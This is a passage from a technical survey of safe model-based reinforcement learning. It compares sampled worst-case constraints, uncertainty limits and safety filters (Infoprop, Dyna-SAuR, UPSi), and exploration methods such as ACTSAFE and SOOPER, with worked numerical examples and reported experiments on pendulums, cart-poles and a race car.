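If δ = 0.05, B = 1 and the small-ball exponent is 2, a system with two state coordinates, such as a pendulum (angle and angular velocity), has p = e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067 and needs about 444 samples. A system with four coordinates, such as a pole hinged on a moving cart, has p = e⁻¹⁰ and needs about 66,000 samples. The race car, with seven coordinates, would need about 119 million.

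Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process tests. Under the same assumed exponent, the lemma guarantees only an 18 percent chance that at least one of 30 samples is close with two coordinates, and a 0.14 percent chance with four.

An exponent of 2 is also far too optimistic. Suppose the standard deviation σ is 1 at some input before any data arrive. A function that stays within ζ of zero everywhere must do so at that input, where its value is a standard normal variable. Such a variable falls within ζ of zero with probability e⁻² when ζ is about 0.17, so an exponent of 2 requires a ζ of at least about 0.17. In the ten-step example with two coordinates and σ_w = 0.1, the margin would then be at least 240, while the total cost cannot exceed 10.

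Keeping the margin to half the budget of 1 would require a ζ of about 0.00035. By the same reasoning, the formula then gives at least 100 million samples for two coordinates and more than 10¹⁶ for four. Prajapat and colleagues show that as the tolerance ζ shrinks further, the number of samples can grow exponentially with a power of 1/ζ for Matérn kernels, a common family that allows rougher functions. For the smoother squared-exponential kernel, it grows more slowly, but still faster than any fixed power of 1/ζ.

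Far fewer samples are needed if the Gaussian process has already seen data, because the samples then lie close together. After fitting 36 data points from a simulated pendulum with one unknown function of two inputs, Prajapat and colleagues needed 70 samples for a tolerance of 0.002 and a 99.9 percent guarantee. For the lane-changing car, which has three unknown functions, they tried 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples, and beyond a certain number the tolerance hardly improved. They estimated the small-ball probability by counting how many draws fell near the mean, which becomes impractical when such draws are very rare.

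Vignola and colleagues describe their formula as a worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. That may well be true, because it is enough for one sampled car to perform about as badly as the real one under the policies the agent considers, even if no sample matches the real car at every state and action. With 30 samples, though, the evidence for safety has to come from experiments.

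### Tests on a pendulum and a cart-pole

Vignola and colleagues tested the sampled constraint on two simulated tasks, each with five random seeds. In the first, a motor must swing a hanging pendulum upright, and the cost is the pendulum's angular speed, with a budget of 6. In the second, a pole is attached to a cart and the agent can only push the cart. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre, with a budget of 1.5. They supplied some data in advance for the cart-pole task to give the agent a safe start.

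SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode on both tasks and reached nearly optimal returns. A version that enforced the cost constraint only on the Gaussian process's mean prediction exceeded the budget on both tasks. Constraining only the mean does not require a margin below the budget, so even a small prediction error can push the actual cost above it.

The planner in these tests enforces the constraints only approximately. It subtracts a fixed multiple of any excess cost from the return, so a large enough gain in reward could in principle outweigh a small violation. According to the paper, adjusting the multiple during planning would enforce the constraints more strictly but require more computation.

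They also compared three ways of drawing the 30 samples. The first follows the theorem by drawing functions once at the start and clipping them after each episode, although it can only represent the functions approximately. The second draws new functions from the updated Gaussian process in every episode. The third, called TS1, picks a new random prediction for each step of each simulated run instead of drawing functions. The table gives the final returns (higher is better) with the standard deviation over the five seeds.

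| Sampling scheme | Return, pendulum | Return, cart-pole | Budget exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions drawn once, then clipped | −190.3 ± 1.1 | −274.8 ± 1.2 | never |
| New functions every episode, then clipped | −195.6 ± 7.0 | −275.1 ± 1.1 | slightly, on the cart-pole |
| TS1 | −185.5 ± 2.6 | −274.8 ± 1.2 | never |

The violation in the worst single run averaged 0.025 over the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.057. These figures would result if four seeds had no violation and the fifth exceeded the budget by about 0.13, or 8 percent. One seed in five is too little evidence to conclude that redrawing is less safe. In theory, redrawing can also be safe if the allowed failure probabilities of all the episodes sum to at most δ. The required number of samples then grows slowly from episode to episode if nothing else changes, though the new data may reduce it.

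Vignola and colleagues used TS1 for their main tests, including the comparison with the mean-only version, because it is fast and matches the sampling in ACTSAFE, but the safety theorem does not apply to it. With TS1, the errors at different steps are independent and partly cancel, whereas a real car with less grip than expected has less grip in every fast turn. Ten errors of equal size add up to ten times a single error if they all point the same way, but typically to only about three times if they are independent. TS1 can therefore underestimate the danger of a persistent error, although it did not lead to any violations on these two tasks.

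## Upper limits on uncertainty

An upper limit on epistemic uncertainty is cruder than the worst-case constraint because it forbids even the car's harmless spin on open floor, but it can rule out dangerous actions that a test on a few models misses. For example, five neural networks may disagree widely about a fast turn without any of them predicting the crash that would really happen. A worst-case test over those networks would allow the turn, whereas an upper limit would reject it because the networks disagree.

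### Limits on the agent and limits on its simulations

A threshold guards against a single very inaccurate prediction by requiring s(z) ≤ κ at each predicted step, where s(z) is the model's uncertainty at a state and action and κ is a constant. A budget applies to the whole plan and requires J_s ≤ κ, where J_s is the plan's total uncertainty, so it also limits small errors that build up. Suppose one ten-step plan has an uncertainty of 0.02 at every step, and another has 0.15 at one step and almost none elsewhere. A threshold of 0.1 permits only the first plan, while a budget of 0.18 permits only the second, because the first plan's uncertainties add up to 0.2.

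A penalty on uncertainty is a softer limit, since the agent can still enter regions of high uncertainty if the reward is high enough.

Another kind of limit applies to the agent's simulations. Many agents train their policy on imagined rollouts, which are runs simulated in the learned model. Ending a rollout when the uncertainty gets too high keeps unreliable data out of training, but it does not stop the real car from entering states where the model is uncertain. The policy still outputs an action in every state, including those no rollout reached.

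### Penalties and hard costs

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, limit uncertainty for agents that learn from a fixed data set. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (Radic Webster and Flach, 2021) briefly describes both. MOPO penalises the maximum variance of an ensemble's predictions. MOReL ends the simulated run with a heavy penalty when the largest disagreement between the networks marks a state and action as unfamiliar. The penalty teaches the policy to avoid unfamiliar states and actions, which ending the run alone would not do.

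Radic Webster and Flach themselves put a soft penalty into a planner that chooses actions while the machine is running. The planner samples many action sequences, simulates each with an ensemble and scores it by

R = Σ r(x, a) − β ω

Here ω is the variance of the simulated states, and β is a weight, whereas in earlier sections it was the width of the confidence band. Predictions spread out as they reach further ahead, so the method divides the variance at each step by its usual size at that distance. Otherwise the penalty would fall mainly on the last steps of every plan.

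The experiment used a cart-pole and three random seeds, with all training data removed in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. With the penalty, the planner spent less time in the removed region but also earned less reward, and β controlled this trade-off. Because the removed region was no more dangerous than its mirror image on the other side, the experiment tests whether the planner avoids unfamiliar states, not how often doing so prevents an accident.

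In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) compared soft and hard costs on a simulated off-road vehicle. A soft cost grows in proportion to the uncertainty. A hard cost is a fixed penalty, as large as the penalty for leaving the track, added at every step whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The table shows how fast the vehicle rolled from side to side, in radians per second.

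| Planner | Soft cost | Threshold for hard cost | Mean roll rate | Highest roll rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | no | none | 0.28 | 2.46 |
| Soft cost only | yes | none | 0.33 | 2.06 |
| Both costs | yes | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.56 |
| Hard cost only | no | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.60 |

The planner that ignored uncertainty drove over large bumps and eventually overturned the vehicle. With only a soft cost, the vehicle avoided some bumps but still hit the largest one. Adding the hard cost made it slow down and take a detour. The much stricter threshold of 0.02 halved the mean roll rate compared with ignoring uncertainty, but did not reduce the maximum roll rate further than the looser threshold had.

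Kim and colleagues chose a measure of uncertainty that includes random noise, because an unpredictable bump is dangerous whether or not more data would make it easier to predict. This measure suits a vehicle that has finished learning. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) instead penalise noise and reward epistemic uncertainty, with a separate constraint for safety.

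### When to stop trusting a simulation

More recent work separates noise from ignorance before applying a limit. Infoprop, which Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, is a rule for running simulations in an ensemble and deciding when to stop them. Each network e predicts a coordinate of the next state as a normal distribution with mean μ_e and variance v_e. Infoprop combines these predictions into three numbers:

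- v̄, the harmonic mean of the variances v_e, which estimates the noise
- μ̄, the average of the means μ_e, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise
- u, the average of (μ_e − μ̄)², which measures how much the networks disagree

With TS1, the sampling scheme from the main SBSRL tests, each next state ŝ comes from a randomly chosen network. The variance of ŝ is about v̄ + u, so the simulation treats the model's ignorance as if it were extra noise in the world. Infoprop also draws ŝ, but then draws the next state from a normal distribution with

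mean μ̄ + K(ŝ − μ̄) and variance (1 − K) v̄,  where K = v̄ / (v̄ + u)

The first step contributes a variance of K²(v̄ + u) = v̄²/(v̄ + u), and the second contributes v̄u/(v̄ + u). These add up to v̄, so the simulated states vary only as much as the estimated noise.

The second contribution also measures how uncertain the real state remains once ŝ is known. If the networks agree, ŝ determines the corresponding real state exactly, and the remaining variance is zero. The more they disagree, the less precisely ŝ determines that state. Infoprop measures this loss of information as the entropy H of the second distribution, in bits. Each doubling of the distribution's standard deviation adds one bit.

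The formula never gives a standard deviation larger than that of the noise, so H distinguishes poorly between large and very large disagreements. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, disagreements of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give about 0.01, 0.071 and 0.0995. In a coordinate with almost no estimated noise, the result stays low even if the networks disagree widely.

A rollout continues only while

H ≤ λ₁ at the current step, and Σ H ≤ λ₂ over the rollout so far

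After each retraining, the algorithm sets the thresholds by calculating H for every real transition in the agent's memory. λ₁ is the 99th percentile of these values, and λ₂ is 100 times the 1st percentile. Each coordinate of the state has its own thresholds, and the rollout stops when any coordinate exceeds one of them. A rollout can run for 100 steps if the entropy of each step is at the 1st percentile, but only 20 if it is five times as high.

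Frauenknecht and colleagues used these percentiles in all their main tests. The thresholds adjust automatically to the units and noise of each coordinate. However, they depend on the model's performance on its own data, so a model that performs poorly everywhere gets a lenient limit.

On a simulated one-legged robot, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution of states. Two earlier methods used about 10 steps and produced more scattered data. An agent trained on Infoprop data learned at least as well as the better of the two on several tasks, but its learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid. A later overview, *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026), reports that a small unicycle robot trained with Infoprop raced substantially better than a conventional model-based controller after 11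 minutes of real driving.

Infoprop on its own limits only the simulated data. In the 2025 experiments, the agent added random noise to its actions to reach new states quickly, and nothing kept it in the region below λ₁.

### A safety filter that avoids the unknown

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) extends the limit to the real machine. Its algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, learns a control policy that pursues the reward and a filter that corrects the policy's actions. The filter must keep the machine from failing and from entering states where H exceeds λ₁. The user supplies a definition of failure, such as the pole leaning too far, and some initial data.

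A robot that has stumbled beyond recovery will fail even if it has not failed yet, so the filter must intervene earlier. It learns when to do so by reinforcement learning inside the model. It receives a reward of 1 for every simulated step that is safe and has uncertainty below λ₁. The first step that violates either condition ends the rollout with a reward of −1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this is −100, whether the robot has fallen over or merely left the known region. Exceeding λ₂ also ends the rollout, but without a penalty, since it means only that the simulation has become unreliable. The per-step threshold λ₁ thus restricts the real agent, while the budget λ₂ restricts only the simulated data.

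A rollout that ends in this way after T steps has a discounted return of (1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ). The filter's expected return Q therefore gives a lower limit on how long it expects to keep the machine safe and in known territory:

E[T] ≥ ln( (1 − (1 − γ)Q) / 2 ) / ln γ

For Q = 50 this is about 138 steps. The estimate is for the learned model, and applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

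In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a flat boundary. Actions that satisfy w·a ≥ b pass, and the filter replaces any other action with the nearest one that does. The filter's output is a vector q of length between 0 and 1. Its direction is w, and its length determines

b = (2‖q‖ − 1) ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. For a cart whose only action is a force between −1 (left) and 1 (right), q = 0.5 permits only forces to the right. With q = −0.25, every force up to 0.5 passes. A short vector restricts little and a long one restricts almost everything, so the training objective subtracts a multiple of ‖q‖. In a test on the cart-pole without this term, the filter still prevented failures but the control policy earned less.

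Dyna-SAuR works in rounds. Each round fits seven networks to the data and trains a new filter in simulation until its rollouts stop getting longer. Half of these rollouts follow the previous control policy with added noise, and the other half follow pure noise, so that the filter learns to correct both. Many start from states shortly before an earlier failure, where a correction may still help. The agent then trains a new control policy over 40,000 real steps with the new filter in place. The data from these steps enlarge the region below λ₁, so the next filter can permit more.

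### What the experiments found

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten random seeds on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal at position 4.1, close to the end of the track at 4.8. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state coordinates and six motors had to move forward without falling or jumping too high.

On the cart-pole, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed and the best final return of the safe methods. On the walker, it matched the return of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that limits failures only on average. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the comparison methods. Infoprop without a filter had higher returns than all the safe methods, so here too safety reduced reward.

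The failure counts exclude any failures during initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps on the cart-pole and 4 million on the walker, the equivalent of 100 rounds of the walker's later training. A stabilising controller with added random actions collected the data, with no safety constraint. The other methods had the same number of steps before the count began, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But someone with a real walking robot would need existing logs of that size or would have to accept any falls while collecting them.

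The team also checked whether the limit marks the right region. For five successive cart-pole models, they compared predictions with the true dynamics on two grids of 81 by 81 states, with 32 actions per state. Every state-action pair with uncertainty below λ₁ had a prediction error of less than 0.01. The region with errors that small was considerably larger than the permitted one, so the limit was conservative. They did not report the same check for the walker. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that Dyna-SAuR offers no rigorous guarantee.

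*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents a related filter, UPSi, which puts the limit directly into the planner and comes closer to a guarantee. For each proposed action, UPSi looks for a safe plan several steps ahead that changes the action as little as possible. The average of K over all coordinates must stay above a threshold at every planned step, for every state that the noise could lead to. The plan must also end in a set of states where the machine can remain safe. The paper proves that the predicted range of states contains the real one, provided that the networks are unbiased in the permitted region and do not underestimate the noise there.

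The full calculation requires constants that engineers often do not know. The learning tests used a simpler version, which the researchers say breaks the formal guarantees. It still had fewer violations than the older ensemble filter from *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024), which requires every network's prediction to be safe but does not limit uncertainty. The improvement was clearest on the cart-pole and drone tasks, the two with the most state coordinates.

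### How far one observation reaches

All these methods count on the permitted region to grow as data arrive. A Gaussian process with a single input x shows how this works. Take a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, so that the similarity between two inputs is e^(−distance²/2), and let the agent go only where σ ≤ 0.5. After one noise-free observation at x = 0,

σ(x) = √(1 − e^(−x²))

This stays at or below 0.5 until x = √(ln(4/3)) ≈ 0.54. By symmetry the region extends equally far to the left, but we assume the agent moves right.

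If the agent observes the function at 0.54, the edge of the region moves to about 1.30, and an observation there moves it to about 2.09. The second and third observations each extend the region further than the first did, because several points together also reveal the function's slope. If the agent stays at 0, it learns nothing new and the edge stays at 0.54.

### When the region stops growing

Growth requires a model that generalises beyond its data. If the similarity between different inputs were zero, an observation would reduce σ only at that exact input, and the agent could only return to places it had already been. A length scale of 0.1 allows growth but makes every step ten times smaller, so covering a given distance takes about ten times as many observations. Too much generalisation is worse. With an assumed length scale of 10, the first observation opens the region up to x ≈ 5.4.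 If the true length scale is 1, that observation provides almost no information about the function that far away, and the agent enters unknown territory that it believes is safe.

Generalisation is harder in more dimensions. Eisele and colleagues say the walker took 4 million initial steps because its six-dimensional action space had to be covered densely, as the filter certifies half or more of that space at once in some states. Control performance on this task was strong but stopped improving, and they name the region's slow growth in high dimensions as a limitation.

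The agent must also collect data near the edge. In the noise-free example, even a small move helps a lot because two exact observations close together reveal the slope. Noise removes this advantage. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first observation puts the edge at 0.53. A second observation at x = 0.05 moves the edge only to 0.59, whereas a second observation at the edge moves it to 1.25.

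An upper limit gives the agent no incentive to explore, so something else has to push it towards the edge of the region, such as random noise in the actions, an exploration bonus or a reward outside the region. In the cart-pole task, the goal was far from the initial data, so the reward drew the agent outwards. If the best permitted behaviour is well inside the region, an agent that follows only the reward settles there, and the region may never grow to include anything better.

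A limit can also be too strict for the amount of noise in the observations. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, one observation at x = 0 leaves σ just under 0.1 there. A limit of 0.05 on σ then excludes even the place the agent has just visited, leaving it no permitted state unless the initial data contain at least four observations of that place. If the measure of uncertainty includes the noise, as in the vehicle tests of Kim and colleagues, more data may not help. The measured variance levels off at the noise variance of 0.01, so a variance limit of 0.005 would permanently exclude every state.

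UPSi has the opposite difficulty, because K compares the disagreement with the noise. Requiring K ≥ 0.8 allows the networks to disagree by up to half the noise standard deviation, which is 0.05 if that standard deviation is 0.1 but only 0.0005 if it is 0.001. A machine with very little noise therefore needs a very precise model before it may move. Infoprop avoids both problems by using percentiles as thresholds, so 99 percent of the observed transitions meet the threshold in any one coordinate.

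With a fixed kernel, new data can only reduce a Gaussian process's σ. The theory behind UPSi assumes the same of its networks, but retraining a network can make its predictions worse in places. In the Infoprop experiments, rollouts on a simulated four-legged robot became shorter during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this to networks that overfitted the early data and then generalised poorly.

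Even a steadily growing region may never reach the goal if the only way there leads through forbidden states. A car can learn to corner fast by driving each lap slightly faster than the last, because every lap provides data about the next. It can't learn to jump a gap from a ramp in such small steps, because a slightly slower jump ends in the gap. The agent can learn all about the approach and still have no data about the landing. The uncertainty limit then permanently prevents the jump, even if it would have been safe.

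Gronauer and colleagues require each plan to end in a set of known safe states, and their agent can explore further only as that set expands. They note that the set must expand fast enough for the new data to be informative, but slowly enough for the agent to stay safe while collecting it.

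## Exploration bonuses under safety constraints

An exploration bonus can give the agent an incentive to explore, which an upper limit on epistemic uncertainty does not. The argument for why bonuses work without safety constraints does not hold when the agent may use only policies it can certify as safe, because the data it needs may come from behaviour that earns little reward.

### Planning with the best plausible model

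A greedy agent picks the policy with the highest return on average over the plausible models. Curi and Berkenkamp show how this fails on a hanging pendulum that a motor must swing upright. The agent receives a reward only near the top and a penalty whenever it uses the motor. Suppose the reward for a successful swing-up is 100, the motor penalty is 10, and the swing succeeds in 5 percent of the plausible models. The average return is 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so the greedy agent leaves the motor off and gets 0. It therefore learns nothing about swinging and makes the same choice in every later episode.

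An optimistic agent judges each policy by its return in the plausible model where it does best. For the swing-up, that return is 90, so the agent tries it. If the attempt fails, the data rule out some of the models that made the swing-up look promising.

To find the best plausible model, Curi and Berkenkamp's algorithm, H-UCRL, uses the extra controls described earlier. It writes every plausible model in the form

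f̃(z) = μ(z) + β σ(z) η(z),  with η(z) between −1 and 1

for each state coordinate. The function η selects a point inside the confidence band. It costs nothing to use, and an ordinary planner chooses the motor commands and η together. If the nominal model predicts a speed of 1.0 after a push, with σ = 0.1 and β = 2, the planner may pick any speed from 0.8 to 1.2. A little extra speed at each push can carry the simulated pendulum to the top. On the real pendulum, the agent applies only the motor commands.

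In simulation, every method learned the swing-up when motor use was not penalized, because random variation in the actions was enough to find it. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the greedy planner succeeded only sometimes, and with 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. On a robot arm that had to reach a target or push an object, greedy planning did as well as H-UCRL, since the reward rose steadily as the arm approached its goal. H-UCRL did better when the arm received a reward only near the target. H-UCRL also learned faster on a simulated running robot, even without a penalty on actions.

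The tests also included Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model at random for each episode and plans as if it were true. It did worse than H-UCRL on the harder tasks. Curi and Berkenkamp suspect that each network in their ensemble is optimistic in some regions and pessimistic in others, so a single network rarely predicts good results for an entire plan. H-UCRL can use the most favourable prediction at every step.

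### Why a bonus works without constraints

Adding λJ_s to the return has a similar effect. Let π* be the best policy and π_n the policy with the highest sum of return and bonus in episode n. Then

J_r(π*, f) ≤ J_r(π*, μ) + λJ_s(π*, μ)
 ≤ J_r(π_n, μ) + λJ_s(π_n, μ)
 ≤ J_r(π_n, f) + 2λJ_s(π_n, μ)

The first and last lines use the bound on the model's error, |J_r(π, f) − J_r(π, μ)| ≤ λJ_s(π, μ). The middle line holds because no policy has a higher score than π_n. So the return of π_n is at most 2λJ_s(π_n, μ) below the best possible.

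If the agent performs badly, its policy must therefore have a high J_s. Running that policy collects data where the model is uncertain, which lowers J_s. For a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel, J_s cannot stay high for long, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. A greedy agent lacks this guarantee because its policy can perform badly without producing informative data.

Sukhija and colleagues tested this kind of bonus on a physical machine, where a simpler method without the bonus failed to explore meaningfully.

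### Where optimism about reward gets stuck

Under a safety constraint, the agent can choose only from its safe policy set. Suppose the race car has the three policies in the table. The numbers are invented, and λ = 200 as in the earlier ten-step example. The model is uncertain about how quickly the car stops. This uncertainty is harmless on open floor, but on the fast line some plausible models predict that the car brakes too late and hits the tyres.

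| Policy | Return in the nominal model | J_s | Return + 200 J_s | Certified as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drive past the tyres | 5 | almost 0 | 5 | yes |
| Hard braking on open floor | 1 | 0.01 | 3 | yes |
| Fast line past the tyres | 8 | 0.01 | 10 | no |

The agent picks the slow drive, the higher-scoring of the two certified policies. It learns nothing new from the drive, so it picks the same policy in every later episode. The middle line of the argument above fails because π_n now has the highest score only among certified policies, not among all policies.

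Hard braking could provide the data needed to certify the fast line as safe, but its optimistic score doesn't include this benefit. As and colleagues therefore distinguish exploration for reward from expansion, which means reducing uncertainty to certify more policies as safe.

### ACTSAFE: explore first, then pursue reward

ACTSAFE, the algorithm of As and colleagues, expands the safe policy set in a separate first stage. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the reward and runs the certified policy with the highest accumulated uncertainty. It also chooses the plausible model in which that uncertainty is highest, so the planning is optimistic about how much information it will gain. In the second stage, it maximises reward over the expanded set.

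In the theoretical version, the agent certifies a new policy π by comparing it with a policy π′ that it has already certified. The condition is

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where P(π′) is the highest cost of π′ in any plausible model and D(π, π′) limits how much the expected cost can rise when the agent switches from π′ to π. As data arrive, P(π′) falls towards the true cost of π′. This leaves more of the budget d for D, so the agent can certify policies that differ more from π′.

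The first stage always runs the certified policy with the highest J_s, so if that policy's J_s is low, J_s is low for every certified policy. The agent can then estimate the cost of each one almost exactly and add neighbouring policies to the set. As and colleagues prove that this process eventually certifies every policy reachable within a chosen number of expansion steps, except those whose cost is too close to the budget. The final policy is nearly the best of that group. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find a better safe policy if no chain of certified policies leads to it.

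The steps in the proof can be extremely small. If the cost depends only on the state, and two policies' actions differ by a at every step, their formula gives

D = T² C_max L_f a / σ_w

up to a cap, where L_f is the largest change in the next state per unit change in the action. With T = 10, C_max = 1, L_f = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, D is 1,000a. A policy with a worst-case cost of 0.4 and a budget of 1 leaves 0.6 for D, so the actions may change by at most 0.0006. For a throttle that runs from −1 to 1, going from zero to half throttle would take more than 800 such steps.

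The practical version drops D and accepts any policy whose estimated worst-case cost is within the budget. In the tests with camera images, this estimate is the nominal cost plus an uncertainty penalty whose weight As and colleagues chose by hand. The optimiser also uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the estimated cost approaches the budget. When they replaced the barrier with a more common method, the agent exceeded the budget more often but earned slightly more reward.

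### ACTSAFE in experiments

The first tests used Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole. The agent explored for ten episodes without a task and then used the model to plan a swing-up. ACTSAFE had no safety cost on either system during exploration. A version that enforced the limit only on the mean prediction and OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints, both violated it. Both also earned more reward than ACTSAFE in the swing-up, and As and colleagues attribute this difference to ACTSAFE's pessimism.

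The next experiments tested ACTSAFE on simulated robots that navigate from camera images. A neural network with random starting weights cannot predict danger, so every method first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety violations did not count. This is only 4 percent of the five million training steps, but still 200 full episodes. After the warm-up, ACTSAFE violated the constraint much less often than the three competing methods. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an older model-based method with much higher safety costs.

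As and colleagues also trained an agent for 300,000 steps in one simulation and then changed the strength of the motors and the friction of the floor. This imitates moving from a simulator, where the warm-up would harm nothing, to a real robot. Without its pessimism and the barrier, the agent did not always remain safe after the change. Pessimism sometimes lowered the reward here too.

The benefit of exploration was clearest in tasks with sparse rewards. In one, the robot earned a reward only within 0.1 of a button. ACTSAFE did much better than a greedy agent on all three navigation tasks of this kind and exceeded the safety budget only once.

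A sparse cart-pole task, with a penalty on large actions, compared four ways of exploring:

| Method | How it explores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | random actions | no useful policy |
| Greedy | task reward only | no useful policy |
| Optimistic | task reward plus an uncertainty bonus | a useful policy |
| ACTSAFE | uncertainty first, task reward later | the best policy |

The uniform explorer failed even though it could take unsafe actions, so access to more states did not make up for undirected exploration. ACTSAFE outperformed the exploration bonus, which is consistent with the argument for separate expansion, but this result comes from a single task, and a different bonus weight might have narrowed the gap.

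On the same task, the safety limit appears to have made exploration faster. ACTSAFE learned a good enough model in one million exploration steps, while OPAX failed with one million and succeeded with 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the difference to the time OPAX spent in states that the constraint forbids. The reward in this task requires the cart to be near the centre of the track, so the safe region was also the useful one. A constraint that kept the agent away from the reward would not help in this way.

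### SOOPER: one objective and a fallback policy

Wendl and colleagues object that a first stage without reward trains the agent on behaviour unrelated to its task and allows arbitrarily poor performance until the stage ends. Their algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward and information at the same time. For safety, it relies on a cautious prior policy that must be safe under every model that is plausible at the start.

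While the machine runs, SOOPER tracks the accumulated cost. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the prior policy from then on. This estimate uses the uncertainty penalty from the section on worst-case safety. If the total is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose the budget is 1 and the car has accumulated a cost of 0.2. It is about to enter a fast turn, and the estimated future cost of taking the turn and then following the prior policy is 0.5. The total is 0.7, so the car turns. At the next step it is closer to the tyres and the estimate rises to 0.9. The total would be 1.1, so the prior policy takes over. Because the estimate includes the prior policy's own future cost, the switch happens while that policy can still keep the expected total within budget. Budget left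 unused early in the episode remains available later, which lets the car visit states that the prior policy would avoid.

The exploring policy learns in simulation, where a crash harms nobody. A simulated episode ends at the point where the prior policy would take over on the real machine, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's future reward as its final reward. If the car has collected 2 by that point and the prior policy would collect at least 3 more, the run scores 5. A policy that passes the tyres without triggering this fallback might score 8. The agent therefore learns to use the fallback only when it cannot do better without it.

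With this arrangement the planning problem needs no cost constraint, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. At each step the agent maximises

reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) · s(x, a)

where s(x, a) is the model's uncertainty. The first weight makes up for uncertainty about the reward. The second pays for information that will make the fallback less frequent. Since both multiply the same quantity, only their sum affects the agent's behaviour. In the race car example, hard braking scores more than the slow drive once the total weight exceeds 400, because 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5. Reward optimism alone justified a weight of 200, and λ_expand has to supply the rest.

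Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within budget in every episode and its cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Its average regret per episode therefore approaches zero, a guarantee that the ACTSAFE theorem does not give for that algorithm's exploration stage. The proof for SOOPER assumes that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. This is a strong assumption because exploration can take the machine to states that the prior policy was not designed for.

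The guarantee also provides little information about the first episodes because it requires such a large bonus weight. With the values from the earlier discounted example and a reward of at most 1 per step, the formula gives λ_explore ≈ 43,000. The bonus then exceeds the maximum reward per step wherever s is above about 0.00002.

### SOOPER in experiments

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, using prior policies from simulations with different dynamics. They compared it with SAILR, which also has a backup policy, and with two standard methods for constrained problems that do not guarantee safety during learning. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks and, on each, matched or beat every other method that did. It also remained safe when they disturbed every action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although such disturbances violate the theorem's noise assumption.

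On the real race car, which had to drive around three tyres, SOOPER started with a prior policy from a simulator. Over five repetitions, it reached about twice that policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout. It also improved safely on a policy trained from 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving. These figures compare SOOPER with its starting policies, not with other exploration methods.

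The prior policy contributes a lot to these results. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15 and started SOOPER with a policy trained on the larger goal, and SOOPER learned the harder task. A version with the same bonus that used the prior policy only as a fallback, and learned the exploring policy from scratch, did not learn the task within 200 episodes. When SAILR started from the trained policy but used a handwritten braking rule as its fallback, it was safe but learned more slowly.

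When simulated episodes ended early, the agent used the prior policy less and less. Without early termination, it received no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and costs on the cart-pole and the simulated race car stayed high. A variant that kept the fallback and trained the exploring policy with a constrained solver was also safe, but it learned more slowly and earned less reward.

### What can go wrong with a bonus

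Vignola and colleagues argue that the bonus weight needs careful tuning, and SOOPER's tests support this. On the cart-pole, one intermediate weight gave the lowest average regret. Smaller weights left the safe policy set too small, and larger ones sacrificed reward for unnecessary exploration. The difference between weights shrank as training went on, so the choice matters more in a short session with a real machine than in a long simulation. ACTSAFE's first stage needs no weight relative to the reward, but someone must still decide how long it lasts.

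An exploration bonus also shrinks as the agent collects data, so the agent can stop exploring too soon, as in the earlier comparison of three policies. The race car may go back to the slow drive before it has enough data to certify the fast line as safe.

A bonus can also reward information that is irrelevant to the task. Suppose the car can reverse in circles at the far end of the floor, with a return of 1 and a J_s of 0.02. Reversing then scores higher than hard braking at every positive weight, although it reveals nothing about stopping distances near the tyres. The first stage of ACTSAFE would also choose reversing, because it maximises total uncertainty. It would eventually try hard braking, after a delay that depends on how much irrelevant behaviour the car is capable of.

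Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, directs exploration more precisely. It looks for certified states from which some action leads to a state that might be safe but is not yet certified, and visits the one whose safety is most uncertain. If there are none, it reduces the largest uncertainty left inside the certified region, and it turns to reward only when that uncertainty is below a threshold. The search for such states uses f(s, a), the state each action leads to. An agent still learning f would have to predict that state, and its errors could direct it to the wrong part of the boundary.

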